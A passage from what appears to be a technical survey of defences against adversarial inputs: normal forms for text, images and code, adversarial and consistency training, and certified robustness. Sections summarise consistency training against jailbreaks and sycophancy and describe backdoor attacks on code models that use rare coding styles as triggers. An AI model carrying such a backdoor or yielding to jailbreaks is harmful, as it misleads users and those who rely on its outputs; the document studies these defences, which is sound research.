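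| Clusters | S | F | 0.3F + 0.7S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1.00 | 0.426 | 0.828 |
| "at" alone, "abet" with "about" | 1.01 | 0.019 | 0.713 |
| All separate | 1.02 | 0 | 0.714 |

Separating "at" from "about" removes nearly all the loss of fidelity and adds almost nothing to the instability.

The team built codes for the 100,000 most frequent English words it could use and tested them with BERT on six language tasks, such as judging film reviews. Each code was the most common word in its cluster, so BERT would receive "about" in place of "abet". The table gives averages over the six tasks.

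| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| Extra training on random typos | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Connected components | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Looser clusters | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The comparison understates the advantage of the codes. The first three figures under attack come from a limited search, so true robust accuracy is probably lower. With the codes, the many misspellings of a sentence usually map to only a few coded versions, so the team could check them all. The last two figures are therefore exact, except that the team counted a few sentences with more than 10,000 coded versions as failures.

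Clean accuracy also falls by ten points, a large loss that is hard to justify for a system that nobody attacks. On the hardest task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about the same as guessing between the two answers. The codes also don't depend on context, which a human reader would use to work out what "aet" means.

Jones and colleagues also tested an attacker who may freely rearrange the inner letters of each word. Connected components then gave a robust accuracy of 81.4%, much closer to the 86.2% of undefended BERT on clean text. A likely reason is that rearranging letters is reversible. Two words share a code only if they have the same first, last and inner letters, as "trail" and "trial" do, and such pairs are rare. With ordinary typos, long chains of one-way typos join words that have little in common.

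### Turning images the right way up

For rotated images, the natural normal form is the upright image. Researchers call replacing an image with its normal form canonicalization. If the transformations form a group, an image's orbit is also its equivalence group, so Theorem 1 applies, and N must map all images in an orbit to the same member of that orbit.

One way to put an image in standard form under quarter turns is to choose any scoring function E, compute E for all four rotated copies, and keep the copy with the lowest score. Rotating the image by a quarter turn gives the same four copies, so the standard form stays the same unless copies tie for the lowest score.

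*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) builds E from two existing models: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. A low score means the picture looks typical of the photographs those models learned from. The method, FoCAL, needs no training of its own. In tests on images rotated in steps of 45 degrees, it matched or beat a method trained specifically to undo rotations, with a lead of up to 11 percentage points on ImageNet.

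FoCAL is less impressive when compared with ordinary training. On rotated CIFAR-10 test photographs, a network trained on rotated copies scored 72.0%, FoCAL without such training scored 72.1%, and the two together scored 73.2%. FoCAL is also slow because it scores every candidate with large models. As Singhal and colleagues point out, an invariant answer can still be wrong. If E scores the upside-down version of a photograph best, the classifier will always receive that photograph upside down.

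When there are too many candidates to try them all, the normalizer has to search for the lowest score. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes the functions that such methods minimize as highly rugged. A search may therefore stop at different low points for two rotated copies of the same image and give them different standard forms, which is the same failure that occurs when a program has two normal forms.

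### Why standard orientations must jump

If the attacker can also make small changes to the image, one such change may alter which orientation the normalizer picks, and the classifier then receives a very different picture.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that for many transformations no normalizer can avoid such jumps. Their simplest example is the number line, where the attacker may add or subtract any whole number. A normal form must then be N(t) = t + k(t), where k(t) is a whole number. If N is continuous, so is k, and a continuous function with only whole-number values must be constant. But then N(t + 1) = N(t) + 1, although t and t + 1 should have the same normal form. For example, a normalizer that keeps only the fractional part of t jumps from just below 1 to 0 whenever t reaches a whole number.

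Their main results concern point clouds, which are lists of points such as those from a laser scanner. Dym and colleagues prove that every rule for rotating clouds of two or more points in the plane to a standard position has jumps somewhere. For example, a rule could rotate each cloud until its first point lies on the right-hand side of the horizontal axis. If that point moves from (0.001, 0) to (−0.001, 0), the rule turns the whole cloud by 180 degrees. In d dimensions, rotation rules have jumps for clouds of at least d points. Rules that put the points of a cloud in a standard order also have jumps if there are at least two points and two dimensions.

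An exact normal form is still possible if one accepts the jumps. *LexiCan* (2026) provides one for every point cloud, including symmetric ones, where several orientations look the same. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) argues that jumps are acceptable for machine learning if they occur only on a set of measure zero, which random data would hit with probability zero. That is reasonable for ordinary data, but it protects less well against an attacker, who only needs an input close enough to a jump to push it across.

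Dym and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's output over several orientations, with weights that change gradually as the input changes, so that one orientation doesn't suddenly replace another. For n points in the plane, at most n orientations are needed. In three dimensions the limit is n(n − 1), which is nearly a million for a cloud of 1,000 points.

When the only transformations are the four quarter turns, averaging the network's output over all of them takes little compute and introduces no discontinuities. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, tested this on rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary network scored 94.7%, a network with a learned standard orientation 96.5%, and an average over the four turns 97.3%. Averaging therefore gained 0.8 percentage points over the learned orientation, but it required four times as many evaluations of the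 network.

The choice of standard form can matter more than that. Sverdlov and colleagues also put the points of 3D shapes in a standard order before giving them to a simple network. The network recognised 44.1% of shapes from 40 categories without ordering, 69.2% when the points were sorted by the first coordinate, and 74.2% when they were ordered along a Hilbert curve, which winds through space so that neighbours on the curve are also close together. Sorting by one coordinate can place two distant points next to each other in the list, and a small movement can then swap them.

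*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that FoCAL isn't guaranteed to be continuous, so a small change to the input may switch the view it selects. The paper instead adapts the standard form to the particular network and gives conditions under which the combination is continuous. This is consistent with the theorem by Dym and colleagues, which rules out a normalizer that keeps *every* continuous classifier continuous.

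Some evidence suggests that exact invariance to rotation comes with greater sensitivity to noise. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested ten kinds of network on five collections of 3D objects. In four of the five collections, the three networks designed to ignore rotation were among the most sensitive to small random movements of the points. Rotating each object's points to line up with its main axes had the same drawback. But training removed much of the difference. After all ten were retrained on rotated, noisy and partly hidden shapes, the best rotation-invariant network and the best standard network both scored 82.3% on a separate set of corrupted shapes. Defenders therefore seem able to reduce the sensitivity to noise, although random noise is a much weaker test than an attacker who looks for a jump.

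### Errors of learned orientation finders

Many image normalizers are themselves trained models, and they inherit the faults of their training data. They usually learn what "upright" means from photographs that are assumed to be upright already. Schmidt and Stober (2025), in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment*, point out that the photographs in real collections are rarely all upright, since people photograph moths from above at any angle. Their method trains the normalizer for a few rounds, rotates the training images with the highest loss to the orientation the normalizer predicts, and repeats.

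On a collection of bird photographs, the best settings re-aligned only 1.2% of the images. Accuracy on rotated test images then rose to about the level of a network trained on rotated copies, so the repaired normalizer was no better than this simpler method.

A normalizer can also damage unaltered inputs. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) studied five models that work out camera positions from sets of twelve photographs. Turning three of the twelve sideways lowered the models' accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.03 to 0.36. Two orientation classifiers turned 95% to 100% of the rotated photographs upright, but they also wrongly rotated 3% to 5% of the upright ones. On sets with no rotated photographs, these errors lowered every model's score by 0.03 to 0.06.

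For the most robust of the five models, trying to correct rotations can therefore do as much harm as the rotations themselves, even if every set contains rotated photographs. For the least robust, correction would help overall if even a fifth of the sets contained them. A third tool, which estimates the direction of gravity, left all the upright photographs alone and corrected 97% of those the team had turned sideways. But it corrected only 15% of the upside-down ones, so an attacker who knew which tool the defender used would turn the picture by 180 degrees.

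## Adversarial training, and how it compares with standard forms in experiments

Normalization works best for changes that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training can also handle one-way changes, such as adding API calls to malware, because it needs only an attack algorithm that searches the reachable set. But the trained model withstands only the kinds of attack that the search finds, and searching for altered programs is slow.

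### Training on the worst reachable input

For a relational adversary, the training problem is

min over f of Σ max over z in T(x) of ℓ(f, z, y),

where the sum runs over the training examples (x, y) and ℓ is the loss. This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with the reachable set in place of the ball.

Training alternates between two steps. The defender first holds the model fixed and searches each T(x) for the version with the highest loss. The defender then adjusts the model to lower its loss on those versions, keeping the original labels. The defender must repeat the search after each adjustment, because lowering the loss on one version of an input may raise it on another.

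A real attack algorithm A returns some member of T(x), but not always the worst one, so

ℓ(f, A(x), y) ≤ max over z in T(x) of ℓ(f, z, y).

Training lowers the left side, but the right side can stay high. Suppose the search only ever changes one word of the 20-word message, which has five choices per word. The filter may learn to recognise all 80 resulting versions and still miss one with two changed words.

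For small pixel changes, the search for an adversarial example is a few gradient steps on the same graphics processors that train the network. Source code is harder, because the attack has to rewrite programs on ordinary processors and check that each result is still valid. In the authorship experiment by Wang and colleagues, each training set has 1,428 programs, so ten rounds of training take 14,280 searches. Their method also needs a model with gradients, so unlike normalization, it doesn't work for a random forest, which classifies by a vote among many decision trees.

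### Penalising inconsistent answers

A cheaper approach is to take equivalent inputs that are already available and penalise the model for treating them differently. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) gives a typical loss for language models:

L = λ₁·(loss on the original) + λ₂·(loss on the paraphrase) + λ₃·JS(p, q).

Here p and q are the model's output probabilities for the two wordings, and the weights λ set the balance between accuracy and consistency. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

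JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ), with m = (p + q)/2.

The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal and at most log 2 (about 0.69). If a filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.5 for another, the divergence is about 0.10.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) averages the divergence over every pair of wordings, treating none as the original, so ten wordings give 45 pairs. Before comparing two wordings, it averages the model's word probabilities over all positions in the response. This is simple, but differences at separate positions can cancel out.

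Wang and colleagues object that a penalty of this kind encourages robustness without enforcing it. Training balances the penalty against other errors and applies it only to the pairs in the data. The average penalty can be low even when one wording changes the answer, and an attacker needs only one. The consistency term also ignores the true label, so a model that gives the same wrong answer for every wording would satisfy it.

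Since 2024, researchers have used the same idea to make chatbots ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave the same way with and without such additions. Some additions state the user's opinion, which can lead the model to adopt it, a behavior called sycophancy. Others are jailbreaks, which get the model to grant requests it would normally refuse. They compared an earlier method that works on the model's outputs with a new one that works on its internal activations. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well, but the output method reduced jailbreaks more. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies penalties to two other internal quantities, including the attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. Both penalties were competitive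 with the earlier methods.

Consistency training can also spread the wrong behaviour. If a model refuses a plain request but grants the jailbroken version, training could make its responses match by teaching it to grant both. The method therefore has to use the answer to the plain prompt as the target, and that answer has to be good. *Position* (2026) cites an experiment in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built to study such faults.

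Safety filters have to give all paraphrases of a text the same score, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) considers how to choose that target score. Averaging the paraphrases' scores can produce a poor target. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 average 0.43, which is far from all three. The paper instead uses a more conservative rule that accounts for the skew of the scores.

For source code, *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) found that equivalent rewrites consistently lowered the performance of four models that classify or compare programs. Pretraining on such rewrites made the models more robust without harming their ordinary performance. *SemRep* (2026) reports that a code-editing model trained on meaning-preserving transformations was 6.7% more consistent than the best earlier method. But a model that handles prepared rewrites well may still fail against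 an attacker who searches for a damaging one.

### Learning the reachable set from pairs of images

Some harmless changes are easy to photograph but hard to describe by rules, such as a change in the lighting of a room. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the reachable set from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. They train a network g that takes an image x and a list of numbers u and produces an altered image. The learned set is

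T(x) = { g(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε }.

This again uses a norm ball, but the ball limits the transformation's parameters instead of the pixels. An attacker can search this ball with ordinary gradients.

During training, a second network takes both images in a pair and summarises the change as u, and g learns to rebuild x̃ from x and u. The training also keeps u close to the values that a third network predicts from x alone. Wong and Kolter prove that if this training succeeds, the learned set contains a close match for the real altered image, and random draws from the set are reasonably likely to resemble that image.

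Both properties mainly guard against leaving out real meaning-preserving changes. They don't ensure that every generated image keeps its true label, so the set may still include images whose label has changed. The set also allows only one use of g. An attacker who could apply g repeatedly would reach more images, just as chaining norm-bounded steps can reach points outside the original norm ball.

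The first test used CIFAR-10 photographs and twelve kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. In the table, the worst case is the most damaging image that an attack found in the learned set. The two radii correspond to the median and 75th percentile of the size of u across the real corruptions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
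|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted photographs | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random draws from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

At the smaller radius, random draws account for most of the improvement over training on the corrupted photographs, and searching for the worst case adds only 2.8 points. At the larger radius, the search adds 12.2 points. But the attacks in the last two columns search the same learned set that the last two models trained on, so they don't test changes that g can't produce. Some of the benefit carried over to three kinds of corruption not used in training, on which the adversarially trained model scored 89.9%, compared with 85.0% for the one trained on the corrupted photographs.

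The second test used photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and the model had to label the materials in each picture. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary changes in lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%. The method is therefore better suited to systems where attacks are expected than to those that only face ordinary changes in lighting.

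*Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method that needs no pairs. It searches the internal code of an existing image generator for directions that change one attribute, such as lighting or hairstyle. Someone still has to decide which attributes are irrelevant to the task. A new hairstyle doesn't change the label if the task is to identify a person, but it does if the task is to recognise hairstyles.

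Learned sets are riskier for programs than for images. A poor output from an image generator is still an image, but a small error by a program generator can produce code that crashes or behaves differently from the original.

### Normalizing first and attacking afterwards

Wang and colleagues combine the two defences. They normalize the changes that work in both directions and train adversarially on the rest:

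min over f of Σ max over A of ℓ(f, A(N(x)), y).

The defender runs the attack from each training example's normal form and trains the model on the result. For new inputs, the model still outputs f(N(x)).

Normalization leaves the attack far less to search. In the malware data, pairs of equivalent API calls allow up to 3^1,500 versions of an input. Normalization reduces these to one, so the attack has to search only over which calls to add. The normalizer excludes one-way changes because merging them could lower the best possible robust accuracy.

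In training, the attack changes a program after normalization, but a real attacker changes it before. This makes no difference for API calls, since adding a call and then merging equivalents gives the same list as merging first and then adding the merged entry. The order can matter for source code, however. If the training attack inserts unused code with a `for` loop into a normalized program, the model trains on an input it will never receive at test time, because the normalizer would have turned that loop into a `while` loop. Normalizing again after the attack fixes this.

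### The authorship experiment

Wang and colleagues tested normalization and adversarial training separately on the authorship data from Quiring and colleagues, which consist of 1,632 C++ files written by 204 programmers to solve eight problems. In each of eight runs, the models trained on the solutions to seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the remaining one.

The team attacked a random forest and an LSTM, which is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. All the attacks used the tree search by Quiring and colleagues. The basic attack chose its edits without accounting for the normalizer. The adaptive attack ran the normalizer on every candidate program and used the resulting score to plan its next edit. Both could use only the 35 transformations that the normalizer covers, while a third attack, also adaptive, could use all 42.

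| Model | No attack | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive, all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normalized | 78.7% | 73.7% | 71.2% | 49.9% |
| Random forest, normalized | 76.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 37.3% |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 76.7% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| LSTM, undefended | 88.4% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| Random forest, undefended | 90.4% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 1.0% |

Normalization gave the best accuracy under every attack, and the normalized LSTM also did slightly better than the adversarially trained one on unaltered programs. With an exact normal form, the adaptive attack would have had no effect, so the drop from 78.7% to 71.2% suggests that normalization left some equivalent programs in different forms.

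In the last column, the attack also used seven transformations outside the relation, mainly for renaming and function in-lining, and the normalized LSTM dropped another 21 points. It still did far better than the undefended model, because the attack had to rely mostly on those seven.

Normalization lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy by 9.7 points, which pays off only if enough inputs come from attackers. If a share s of the programs has been altered by the adaptive attack, the expected accuracies are

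- normalized: 78.7 − 7.5s
- undefended: 88.4 − 67.3s.

They are equal at s ≈ 0.16, so normalization helps if more than about one program in six is an attack. With all 42 transformations, the threshold is 17%. That is a high share for most collections of code, but an attack is more likely when a court has one disputed program from a suspect with a motive to disguise it.

### Why adversarial training did so badly

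Adversarial training used only a reduced version of the attack. To finish within a month on a 72-core server, the team cut the maximum search depth from 25 to 5 and the number of random play-outs per node from 50 to 10. The team also started from the ordinary trained model and generated new altered programs only at the start of each pass through the data, so that it could produce them in parallel.

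The model's accuracy was about 60% against the weakened attack used in training, but 30.8% against the full attack. A developer who tested it only with the weakened attack would have thought it about twice as robust as it was.

Even this reduced training took more than 20 days. The undefended models took less than 12 hours to train, and normalization added less than 12 hours more. If training time is proportional to both the depth and the number of play-outs, training with the full attack would take 25 times as long, or about 500 days on the same server.

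The experiment therefore shows that normalization gave much more robustness for the computation it used on this task, but it doesn't show how well adversarial training could do with a strong search. A faster rewriting tool or a larger computer might narrow the gap considerably. The normalizer also had an advantage in the main test because its designers knew the attack's list of transformations and built rules for 35 of them. The experiment didn't include the combined method, and a natural next test would be to normalize those 35 and train adversarially on some of the other seven.

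### The malware experiment

For malware, the team did test the combined method, against an attacker who could add API calls or replace them with equivalent ones. All four detectors were neural networks with three hidden layers of 300 units. The combined detector merged equivalent calls and was trained adversarially on additions. The second was trained adversarially on both additions and replacements, and the third, a 2018 design, on additions alone.

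| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed, under attack | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined method | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |
| Adversarial training, additions and replacements | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Adversarial training, additions only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Undefended | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

The third row shows that adversarial training gives little protection against a transformation left out of training. The second detector trained on replacements as well, but only with fast gradient-based attacks. Most of its misses came from a search through groups of equivalent calls, which was too slow to use in training. The combined detector merges these calls, which leaves that search little to exploit.

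The combined method catches 94.5% of disguised malware, while the undefended detector catches none, and this gain is worth wrongly flagging another 1.9% of harmless files. But all four detectors raise too many false alarms to be used alone. If 1,000 of a million files were disguised malware, the combined detector would catch about 945 of them and wrongly flag about 119,000 harmless files, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

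The team didn't test normalization without adversarial training, so we can't tell from the table how much each part contributes. On unaltered files, the combined detector missed slightly less malware than the undefended one, which suggests that merging equivalent calls removed little information useful for detection.

A more serious limitation is that the attacks changed lists of zeros and ones. Nobody built the altered programs or checked that they still ran. The groups of equivalent calls came from four naming patterns that the team chose using expert knowledge:

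- the same function name in different Windows libraries, such as `memcpy` in `crtdll.dll` and `msvcr110.dll`
- names with and without the ending `Ex`, which marks an extended version
- names with and without the ending `A` or `W`, for single-byte and wide characters
- names with and without the ending `_s`, which marks a secure version.

These functions do similar jobs, but an attacker can't always swap them just by changing the name. A wide-character function needs its text in a different encoding, and many secure versions need an extra argument for the buffer size. A malware author could often make these changes, so the attack is plausible, but some of the lists that fooled the detectors may not match a program that anyone could easily build. The patterns also miss functions that do the same job under unrelated names. Swaps using those functions fall outside the relation, so the 5.5% would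 not apply to an attacker who made them.

### Later tests of normalized code

More recent work on language models confirms that a normalizer has to be part of training as well as use. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested models that look for security flaws in C and C++ functions. Developers often strip unnecessary spaces and line breaks from such code, but the rules differ between models. PDBERT, the best of the small models, was trained on code that kept its line breaks. Removing line breaks doesn't change what a program does, but removing them from the test code lowered PDBERT's performance by about 6.9%. The normalize-and-predict method avoids this mismatch by applying N to the training data too, but adding a code cleaner in front of a finished model may make the model worse.

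Li and colleagues also rewrote the test functions in four ways, producing 48,182 equivalent variants of 23,144 functions. Reversing the condition of an `if` statement and swapping its branches lowered average performance by 15.8%, while splitting a compound condition into separate branches lowered it by 1.3%. One model, UniXCoder, lost 0.1% on average across the four rewrites. The researchers credit its earlier training, which taught it to give similar representations to related inputs. That explanation would support consistency training, but UniXCoder differs from the other models in more than one way. The test applied each rewrite at one place at a time and didn't search for the worst combination.

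A language model can act as the normalizer when fixed rules don't cover the attack, as with variable names. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to replace strange names with conventional ones before another model classifies the code. They compared this defence with adversarial fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on altered code. The table shows the share of successful attacks on which each defence restored the correct answer.

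| Model and task | Adversarial fine-tuning | Rewriting the names |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, recognising equivalent code | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| CodeGPT, recognising equivalent code | 20.8% | 98.2% |
| PLBART, finding security flaws | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| CodeBERT, authorship, ALERT attack | 65.4% | 76.9% |

Rewriting was usually better, but the 20.8% looks more like a failed training run than a general limit, since fine-tuning reached about 89% on the same task for both other models. The attacks also targeted the classifiers without the rewriting step. An adaptive attacker would look for names that the rewriting model leaves alone or replaces badly. Wang and colleagues found that their fixed rules lost only 2.5 points on the LSTM when the attack became adaptive. That result may not carry over to a language model, which may give two equivalent programs different names. The system also mistook between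 4% and 9% of unaltered programs for attacks at the suggested threshold.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, rewrite programs to correct a model's mistakes on ordinary inputs. Their system tries equivalent versions of a program and keeps the one on which the model's answer seems most reliable. In preliminary tests on finding security flaws, this raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.4% to 71.5% and GraphCodeBERT's from 63.0% to 65.3%, without retraining. It took 50 to 59 seconds per input, or about 14 to 16 hours for 1,000 functions checked one at a time. Because the chosen version depends on the search, equivalent programs may end up in different forms. An attacker might also steer the search towards a version on which the model is confidently wrong.

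Another option is to remove code that doesn't matter for the task. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, keep only the parts of a program that could affect a possible security flaw, which shortens the code by 68% to 91%. They report that detection stays reliable under various changes to the code's syntax. Shortening the code removes many places where an attacker could make harmless-looking edits, but the method works only if the selection tool keeps the flaw.

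### Normalization and poisoned training data

Normalization has worked less well against backdoors, a training-time attack. The attacker adds training examples that have a false label and a hidden pattern, called a trigger. The trained model behaves normally except on inputs that contain the trigger. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, use rare but valid coding styles as triggers, such as writing `i+=1` where most programmers write `i++`.

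They tested whether imposing a uniform style would remove one such trigger when 5% of the training examples were poisoned. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 89.1% of the time. Converting the trigger into another style of the same type reduced this to 7.2%. Standardising an unrelated part of the code left it at 89.0%, because the trigger was still there. The defender therefore has to guess which kind of style the attacker chose, or standardise all of them.

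When the defender happened to choose the trigger as the standard style, the attack's success rate rose to 99.2%. Ye and colleagues explain that this spreads the trigger to more examples. The result is surprising, because if every training example has the same style, the model can't use that style to distinguish the poisoned ones. With a complete normalizer, it shouldn't matter which of two equivalent styles becomes the standard. The conversion may have missed some examples, in which case the experiment shows the danger of partial normalization rather than a flaw in normal forms.

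Ten language models, each asked to rewrite the code in a standard style, removed 48% to 77% of these triggers, depending on the model, and 78% to 100% of older kinds, such as code that never runs or odd variable names. A rare loop style looks like a programmer's preference, so a model asked to tidy the code is less likely to change it. Rewriting a large training collection this way would also be expensive, and Ye and colleagues recommend developing cheaper normalizers that follow fixed rules.

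## Proving that no allowed transformation changes the prediction

Even after adversarial training, a better search might still find an error. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that the classifier gives the same answer on every member of a stated reachable set. It therefore covers every attack that stays within the set, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Why an attack is not enough

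Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof method finds a certificate. For the same classifier and reachable sets,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A proof method can fail on an input where the classifier is robust, so certified accuracy may be lower than the classifier's actual robust accuracy.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, showed that an attack can miss many errors. Their networks read sentences from film reviews letter by letter and classified them as positive or negative. The attacker could replace up to three letters with neighbours on the keyboard. An adversarially trained network kept 74.9% accuracy against a standard attack, but accuracy fell to 25.8% when the team tried every allowed version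 of each sentence. In one case that the attack missed, changing "seen" to "sern" switched the prediction for "you've seen them a million times" from negative to positive.

That short sentence has 2,951 versions, and one sentence in the test set has 1,436,026. Full-length reviews have a median of 10³¹ under the word substitutions studied in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). Checking every version is practical only when few distinct inputs reach the classifier, as with the word codes of Jones and colleagues. Otherwise a proof has to cover many versions at once.

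### Bounding the score over all substitutions

Both 2019 teams adapted to text a method called interval bound propagation, which researchers had already used on image classifiers. It takes a network, a text and a list of substitutes for each word, and has three steps:

1. For each word, take the lists of numbers (vectors) that represent the word and its substitutes. Record the smallest and largest value at each position. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
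2. Pass the box through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit could take.
3. Check whether the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. If it is, the text has a certificate.

Suppose a review reads "great film", and the attacker may change "great" to "good" and "film" to "movie". The word vectors are (2, 1) for "great", (1, 1) for "good", (1, 0) for "film" and (0, 1) for "movie". The classifier adds the four numbers in the review's two word vectors, subtracts 1.5, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero.

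| | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The four actual versions | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The box | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The box for the first word is 1 to 2 and exactly 1, and the box for the second is 0 to 1 and 0 to 1. The lowest total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the review has a certificate. But this total uses (0, 0) for the second word, which is not the vector for "film" or "movie". If the classifier subtracted 2.5 instead, all four versions would still score at least 0.5, but the lowest total over the boxes would be −0.5 and the method would fail to certify the review.

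Deeper networks make this worse. An interval records the range of each value but not how values move together. If one unit computes t and another computes 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2. The next layer starts from these wider ranges and widens them again. If each layer doubled the width, twelve layers would multiply it by 4,096. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) later tested the method on BERT and got no usable certificates.

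Even in a shallow network, the bounds help little unless training keeps them tight. Jia and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the intervals allow. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
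| On the interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

True robust accuracy on these reviews must be between 74.2% and 75.0% in the last row, but could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% in the second. Training on the bound reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. It also made checking fast. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours.

This certificate covers an attacker who can change every word at once. Huang and colleagues made the reachable set smaller by allowing at most δ changes. They take every version with a single change, multiply its displacement from the original by δ, and use the smallest convex region that contains the resulting points and the original. If one change moves the input by a and another moves it by b, making both moves it by a + b, which is halfway between 2a and 2b. The region for δ = 2 therefore contains every version with two changes.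 It also contains points that match no text, so this method can still fail to certify a prediction that no allowed change would alter.

A newer approach bounds how steeply the output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, compute a limit M_j on the slope in each input direction and a limit T_jk on the curvature. They prove that changing the input by δ changes a score by at most

Σ M_j·|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk·|δ_j|·|δ_k|.

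The slope limits hold everywhere, so the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second sum can only loosen it. Any benefit must come from training the network to have low curvature.

Their main results are also not certificates. The "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a question-sorting task is accuracy under one attack, measured only on questions the network got right beforehand. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the network withstood the attack on about 57% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 49% for the team's earlier method, so the gain is about 8 points, not the advertised 23.4. On film reviews with the same kind of network, the new method does slightly worse, at 73% against 76%.

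### Taking a vote over random substitutions

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a voting classifier g, which makes many random changes to the input, runs f on each result and returns the most common label. It needs only f's outputs, not calculations inside the network, so it works with a language model available only through a commercial API.

Suppose g replaces each word with a random pick from a list of five, and the lists for "film" and "movie" have four words in common. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the two random picks can be paired so that they agree 80% of the time. Whenever they agree, f receives the same text and gives the same answer, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than 0.2. After d such changes, the limit is 1 − 0.8^d, or 0.36 for two words and 0.49 for three. With two labels, if "spam" gets 90% of a message's votes, it keeps its majority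 as long as its share falls by less than 0.4, so changing two words can't change the prediction.

If "film" and "movie" had identical lists, swapping them would not affect the vote, however often the attacker did it. But giving every pair of synonyms identical lists means that every word in a chain of synonyms must share the same list. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, a smoothing method called SAFER has a similar problem, because its random replacements link many unrelated words. Its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased.

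Other methods hide words instead of replacing them. Let g keep s of the n words at random and blank out the rest. If the attacker changes d words, the chance that g keeps at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. When g keeps none of the changed words, f receives the same text as before. So each label's share can move by at most Δ, and the leading label stays ahead if its lead over the next one is more than 2Δ. For a 20-word message, the values of Δ are:

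| Words changed | Keep 2 of 20 | Keep 5 of 20 | Keep 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

If 90% of the votes are for "spam", the certificate covers up to four changes when g keeps two words and one when it keeps five. When g keeps ten, even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. The method therefore has to hide more than half of the text, and f may not get 90% of the votes right from the words that remain.

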